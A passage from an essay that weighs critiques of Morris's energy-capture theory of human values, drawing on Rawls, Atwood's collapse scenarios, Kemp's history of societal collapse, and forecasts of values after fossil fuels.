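Morris doesn't expect this to happen. According to Bisin, he thinks that what people call Western values are really industrial ones, and that Asian countries will adopt them if they come to lead the industrial world. But his statistical evidence is thin. He compares countries' scores on a World Values Survey scale, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values, with the share of their economies outside farming. That share accounts for only about 24 percent of the variation in the scores, and Bisin adds that countries where it exceeds four-fifths are spread widely along the scale. The scale covers attitudes to religion,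 family and authority and doesn't directly measure support for democracy. Still, the spread makes it hard to be sure that industry will favour one set of values, so Macedo's case could well arise.

If it did, Morris's two reasons for calling something wrong would conflict. Authoritarian rule would violate the values he holds now, so he could still condemn it. But people who defended free elections would be holding on to the values of a losing system, which would make them backward by the standard he applies to the Taliban. He would have to decide whether success matters to his moral judgements. If it does, democrats should change their minds when they lose. If it doesn't, he can't condemn people for holding farming values just because those values have stopped working.

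Ranalli finds the same confusion in Morris's use of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that people should judge a society as if they did not know what their place in it would be. Morris argues that people reasoning this way would choose equality in a fossil-fuel society but hierarchy in a farming one. Ranalli replies that Morris confuses the kind of society that is suited to win with the kind one would wish to belong to. A society like ancient Rome may last for centuries, but that does little for its slaves, and someone who had to live in a farming society might reasonably prefer the Essenes.

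The spread of farming supports Ranalli's distinction. Bisin discusses the evidence that farming may have left people worse off than foraging had. It could still spread, because farmers destroyed the habitat of the wild plants and animals that foragers lived on, and because growing populations used up the gains from each improvement. If that is right, farming succeeded even though most people would not have chosen it.

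Morris's claim about Rawls isn't absurd, however. A person who didn't know which member of society they would be would care about famine and invasion, and could accept a chief if the alternative was conquest by a neighbour who had one. Rawls allowed that circumstances matter. He imagined city-states that had previously killed their prisoners of war agreeing to enslave them instead, and thought this form of slavery might be less unjust than the earlier custom. But he held that greater gains for some could not justify losses for others. To defend Roman slavery in this way, Morris would have to show that it was better for the slaves than any arrangement their society could have adopted, and Rome's victories in war do not show that.

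Rawls's test is also an odd choice for Morris. The same test gives different answers for farmers and for fossil-fuel societies because their circumstances differ. Someone who uses it to ask whether farmers were right to accept hierarchy is judging their values by a standard they may never have held, and such a standard is what Korsgaard means by a real moral value.

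## Atwood on what happens if civilization collapses

Morris expects today's values to stop being useful fairly soon because he expects the way people get energy to change. He names five shocks that could end the fossil-fuel age badly: mass migration, state failure, food shortage, disease and climate change. If societies fail to cope, civilization could collapse, and energy capture would fall with it. If they do cope, energy capture could rise sharply and change human life as thoroughly as farming did.

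Hanson reports on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Morris thinks a new era could start by 2082, a century after he met Mr. George. It might rest on brain emulation, in which computers run copies of human minds, and Morris considers copying the entire human population. He uses this to answer the worry about falling birth rates, since rich people with few children could still multiply if they were copied often enough. Hanson isn't sure why Morris expects such an era to have new values. He expects them himself partly because emulated minds could run fast enough to fit many generations of selection into a short stretch of ordinary time.

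Atwood's chapter, *When the Lights Go Out*, is mainly about the collapse.

### Fiction as a way of forecasting

Atwood argues that anyone who wants to imagine such a future needs fiction as well as data. She explains why in *Human Values in an Age of Change* (Atwood 2015), a lecture she gave at the University of Utah in the month Morris's book came out. She thinks stories helped early humans prepare for danger, for example by teaching children not to swim where a crocodile had eaten their uncle.

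She then tests this on her audience. She describes how a warming planet leads to wilder weather, poorer harvests and fighting over what is left, a sequence she credits to the Pentagon. She asks whether anyone's blood pressure went up and says it probably didn't, because she gave them no individual to worry about. Her earlier joke that she might have a heart attack at the podium had got their attention.

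This is good evidence that stories hold people's attention, but not that their predictions are accurate. A novelist who needs suspense will usually prefer a disaster to decades of uneventful adjustment. Fiction is more useful for working out how a shock would affect daily life. Morris had already borrowed from fiction in *Why the West Rules—for Now* (2010), where he called the collapse scenario Nightfall, after Isaac Asimov's story about people who burn their cities for light when darkness comes.

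Atwood's method is clearest in an essay for the online magazine *Matter*, which returns to three pictures of a world without oil that she first drew for the German newspaper *Die Zeit* in 2009. In one picture people adapt, in another they are ruined, and in the last some countries manage much better than others. Afflictor's blog post *Open A Can Of Dog Food, Eat It, Then Eat The Dog* reprints part of the ruinous one, in which a bad fairy makes all the oil vanish at once. Food stops reaching the cities and the taps run dry. Within hours people panic, loot the supermarkets and try to empty their bank accounts. Then they hide at home and wait for the authorities, who cannot come because they have no transport either. Writing a story helps Atwood find details like this last one, which she could not have got from figures on energy use.

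Atwood's bad fairy scenario is much harsher than anything likely to happen. Cuba and North Korea both lost most of their cheap Soviet oil in the early 1990s. Cubans went hungry and turned to bicycles, and a famine in North Korea killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, but neither government fell. Atwood allows for this by exempting places with exceptional organisation and leadership. That is a large concession, because it means two countries could suffer the same loss of energy and behave very differently.

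Atwood also argues that tightly connected societies fail together. The end of the Bronze Age supports her. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) describes how a network of states around the eastern Mediterranean, including Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and Babylonia, began to break down in about 1200 BC and collapsed in under a hundred years. He also calculates that states have lasted 326 years on average, but the largest empires only 155. Connections probably make general disasters worse, but they probably also make local ones rarer, because they help societies survive smaller shocks. A country whose harvest fails, for example, can buy grain from one whose harvest didn't.

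Her related claim that a smaller mistake can wreck more intricate technology is less convincing as a general rule. A missing part can stop a car factory, but modern airliners crash far less often than those of the 1950s despite being far more intricate, because engineers learned from each crash and built in backups. The rule fits systems that nobody designed as a whole, such as world trade in food and fuel, better than it fits machines.

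### Oceans and engineered humans

Atwood adds bioengineering and the collapse of the oceans to Morris's five dangers, and calls for "megathinking" to deal with threats on this scale.

Atwood worries about the oceans because people depend on marine algae for oxygen. In a television interview that TheBlaze reported, she said that algae make 60 to 80 percent of the oxygen people breathe, and that humans will choke to death if the sea warms too much. In her chapter, she suggests that if the Agent Orange used in the Vietnam War had gone into the Pacific, nobody would be alive to discuss it now.

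A rough calculation shows that this is far from correct. *Environmental Legacies of the Vietnam War* puts the amount sprayed at about 21 million gallons, a high figure for Agent Orange alone. That is about 80 million litres, or 100,000 tonnes. The Pacific holds roughly 700 million cubic kilometres of water, so an even mixture would contain about one part of herbicide in seven trillion.

Picloram, another herbicide the American military used in Vietnam, gives some idea of the dose needed to harm algae. In samples from Monterey Bay, one part per million reduced photosynthesis by about 10 percent, and a hundred parts per million reduced it by 89 percent. The diluted Agent Orange would be seven million times weaker than the lower dose. Algae live near the surface, but even if all the Agent Orange stayed in the top hundred metres, it would be more than 100,000 times weaker than that dose. To reach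 one part per million in that layer, it would have to stay within about 1,000 of the Pacific's roughly 165 million square kilometres. Picloram is a different chemical, but no plausible difference in toxicity would make up for this much dilution.

Atwood's larger point about oxygen also needs correcting. Scientists usually put the algae's share of oxygen production closer to half, and the atmosphere already holds as much oxygen as all plants and algae produce in several thousand years. The death of the algae would be a catastrophe because nearly everything in the sea depends on them for food, and people would go hungry long before they ran short of oxygen. So the ocean belongs on a list of dangers, but mostly as a cause of the food shortages that Morris already includes.

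Atwood's point about bioengineering is more original, and it is a bigger challenge to Morris's theory. In Utah, she said that because we can alter our descendants' genes, we urgently need to ask which characteristics make us human. Morris treats the core values as fixed, but they could change if parents or governments could edit the tendencies behind fairness or loyalty. Atwood had imagined this in her novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003), in which a scientist releases a plague and leaves behind engineered people who cannot form hierarchies. They eat leaves and grass, so they don't need hunting grounds or fields.

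Morris gives a bleak answer to such questions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that once people can engineer their desires, they will have to decide what they want to want. Morris thinks the real question is what they will want whether they choose to or not, because competition will favour some desires over others. He may be right, but he has no past cases to support this, because in every earlier society he studies, values changed while human nature stayed roughly the same.

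### Herders on horseback

Atwood also points out that Morris's three stages leave out people who lived by herding animals, and she suggests that horse-riding pastoralists may have been the first to make war on a large scale. But the Sumerian cities of Lagash and Umma were fighting with massed infantry by about 2450 BC, well over a thousand years before armies of mounted herders appeared.

The omission of pastoralists still matters. Ranalli says Morris admits it but plays it down, although pastoralists had values of their own, including toughness, loyalty, a code of honour and often belligerence. He adds that warrior herders became the ruling class over farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. Even where native rulers later drove them out, as in Egypt and China, they had a lasting influence on institutions. Some of his examples are doubtful, since many archaeologists now think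 the Hyksos, foreign kings of Egypt, came from settled towns. But the Mongols certainly conquered China and Persia.

If Ranalli is right, some of what Morris calls farming values may not have come from farming. Chinese peasants under the Mongols, for example, had rulers whose outlook had formed on the steppe. Morris could reply that such conquerors either adopted the ways of the farmers they ruled or lost power, which would be a form of selection. The Mongols ruled China for less than a century, so this is a fair answer for the long run, but it leaves open where herding belongs in his scheme. Herders capture energy in a distinct way, through animals that eat grass, so by Morris's own reasoning they should have their own set of values and a column in his table.

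### What survivors would value

Morris's theory has simple implications for the possibilities that trouble Atwood most. If a cataclysm killed everyone, human values would end too. If some people survived, their values would depend on how much energy they could still capture, so survivors who returned to farming should eventually return to something like farming values.

Atwood suggests a faster change. Once the oil has gone, "I" replaces "we" within hours, and "the war of all against all sets in". The phrase comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of one another. Kemp objects that Hobbes had no archaeology or anthropology to draw on, and that his idea was old. The Sanskrit epic the *Mahabharata* already compares people without kings to fish devouring each other.

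The essay also shows less about values than it seems to. In Utah, Atwood distinguished between what people think they ought to do and what they do. A father who robs a supermarket to feed his children may still believe that robbery is wrong, and may go back to paying once there is food to buy.

Kemp's cases show that a collapse need not make people more obedient or more brutal. When the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up in about 2181 BC, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that starving people were eating their children. Kemp finds little evidence of mass starvation. Ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common, and religious objects once reserved for the elite spread more widely. He also relies on a poem, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, whose author complains that servants speak freely and that grain has become common property. Believing one upper-class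 lament while dismissing another is somewhat selective, so the tombs are better evidence. But Egypt had a single king again by about 2055 BC, as Morris would expect of a large farming society.

Greece, where Morris has spent much of his career, is a harder case for him. When the Mycenaean palaces fell in about 1200 BC, the Greeks lost their kings and their writing but went on farming. When large communities grew up again some centuries later, most became the relatively equal city-states of classical times rather than new palace kingdoms.

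A more recent case is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. A decade later, according to Kemp, maternal deaths had fallen by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. Most measures had improved even relative to neighbouring countries, though schooling and literacy got worse. These figures do not reflect the famine that killed more than 200,000 people soon after the government fell. Somalis could also trade with countries that were still functioning and receive money from relatives abroad, which nobody could do after a global collapse.

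If survivors went all the way back to foraging, Morris would expect them to tolerate more violence. Kemp disputes the evidence for this too. He cites a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who looked at almost 3,000 skeletons from before 10,000 BC. Kemp reads it as showing clear evidence of people killing each other at only one site, Jebel Sahaba in Sudan. Another analysis puts violent deaths at 1.3 percent, far below Morris's estimate of around 10 percent for foragers. Many fatal wounds never touch bone, so the true figure could be well above 1.3 percent. Still, Morris's estimate relies on modern foragers, and Kemp points out that ranchers and slave traders did much of the killing in some of the groups with the worst records.

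Even so, Kemp expects future collapses to be far grimmer than past ones. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and more than half of all people live in cities. There are not enough wild plants and animals to feed eight billion foragers. Atwood's looted supermarkets may be a fair picture of the first weeks, but we can learn little from them about what the survivors' grandchildren would believe.

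How quickly those beliefs changed would depend on why people hold their present values. If competition between societies selected those values, survivors might keep believing in democracy and equality for generations after the collapse. If Hanson is right that values depend on wealth, they could change within a lifetime as people grew poor.

### Modern values without fossil fuels

Ranalli thinks Morris considers too few possible futures. Ranalli dismisses the leap to a post-human world because it assumes that energy use per person will keep growing exponentially, which he finds unrealistic. He also denies that the end of fossil fuels must mean collapse. Nuclear and renewable power could replace them, and energy use per person might stay level, settle somewhat lower, or dip and recover. States could still provide the security that people need to pursue their own goals, and people could remain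 as hostile to hierarchy and violence as they are now, or become more so.

Morris should have little trouble accepting this, since his theory doesn't require the energy to come from coal or oil. A society that captured 230,000 kilocalories per person from sunlight ought to have much the same values. It is less certain that it could keep those values with less energy, but there are some grounds for optimism in Britain. Energy use per person there has fallen by about a third since 2000, and the British have not become more willing to accept inherited rank or the subordination of women. Part of the fall came from buying goods made abroad, and a third is not a collapse, but the example suggests that modern values don't weaken every time energy use drops.

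Ranalli expects the kind of energy to matter as well as the amount. Nuclear power would strengthen a state run by technical experts, while widespread rooftop solar panels could favour a more decentralised society. He also thinks political struggle will decide much of the outcome. This leaves more room for choice than Morris's forecast does, but makes the future harder to predict.

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values might change, and draws on Morris's use of ideal types. His types are based on intelligence instead of energy, with societies relying mainly on individual human intelligence, the collective intelligence of groups, or artificial intelligence. Such a forecast does not depend on energy use soaring or crashing, but it is harder to check against the past. Morris can trace the shift from foraging to farming values on several continents,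 but that shift does not look much like a move from one kind of intelligence to another.
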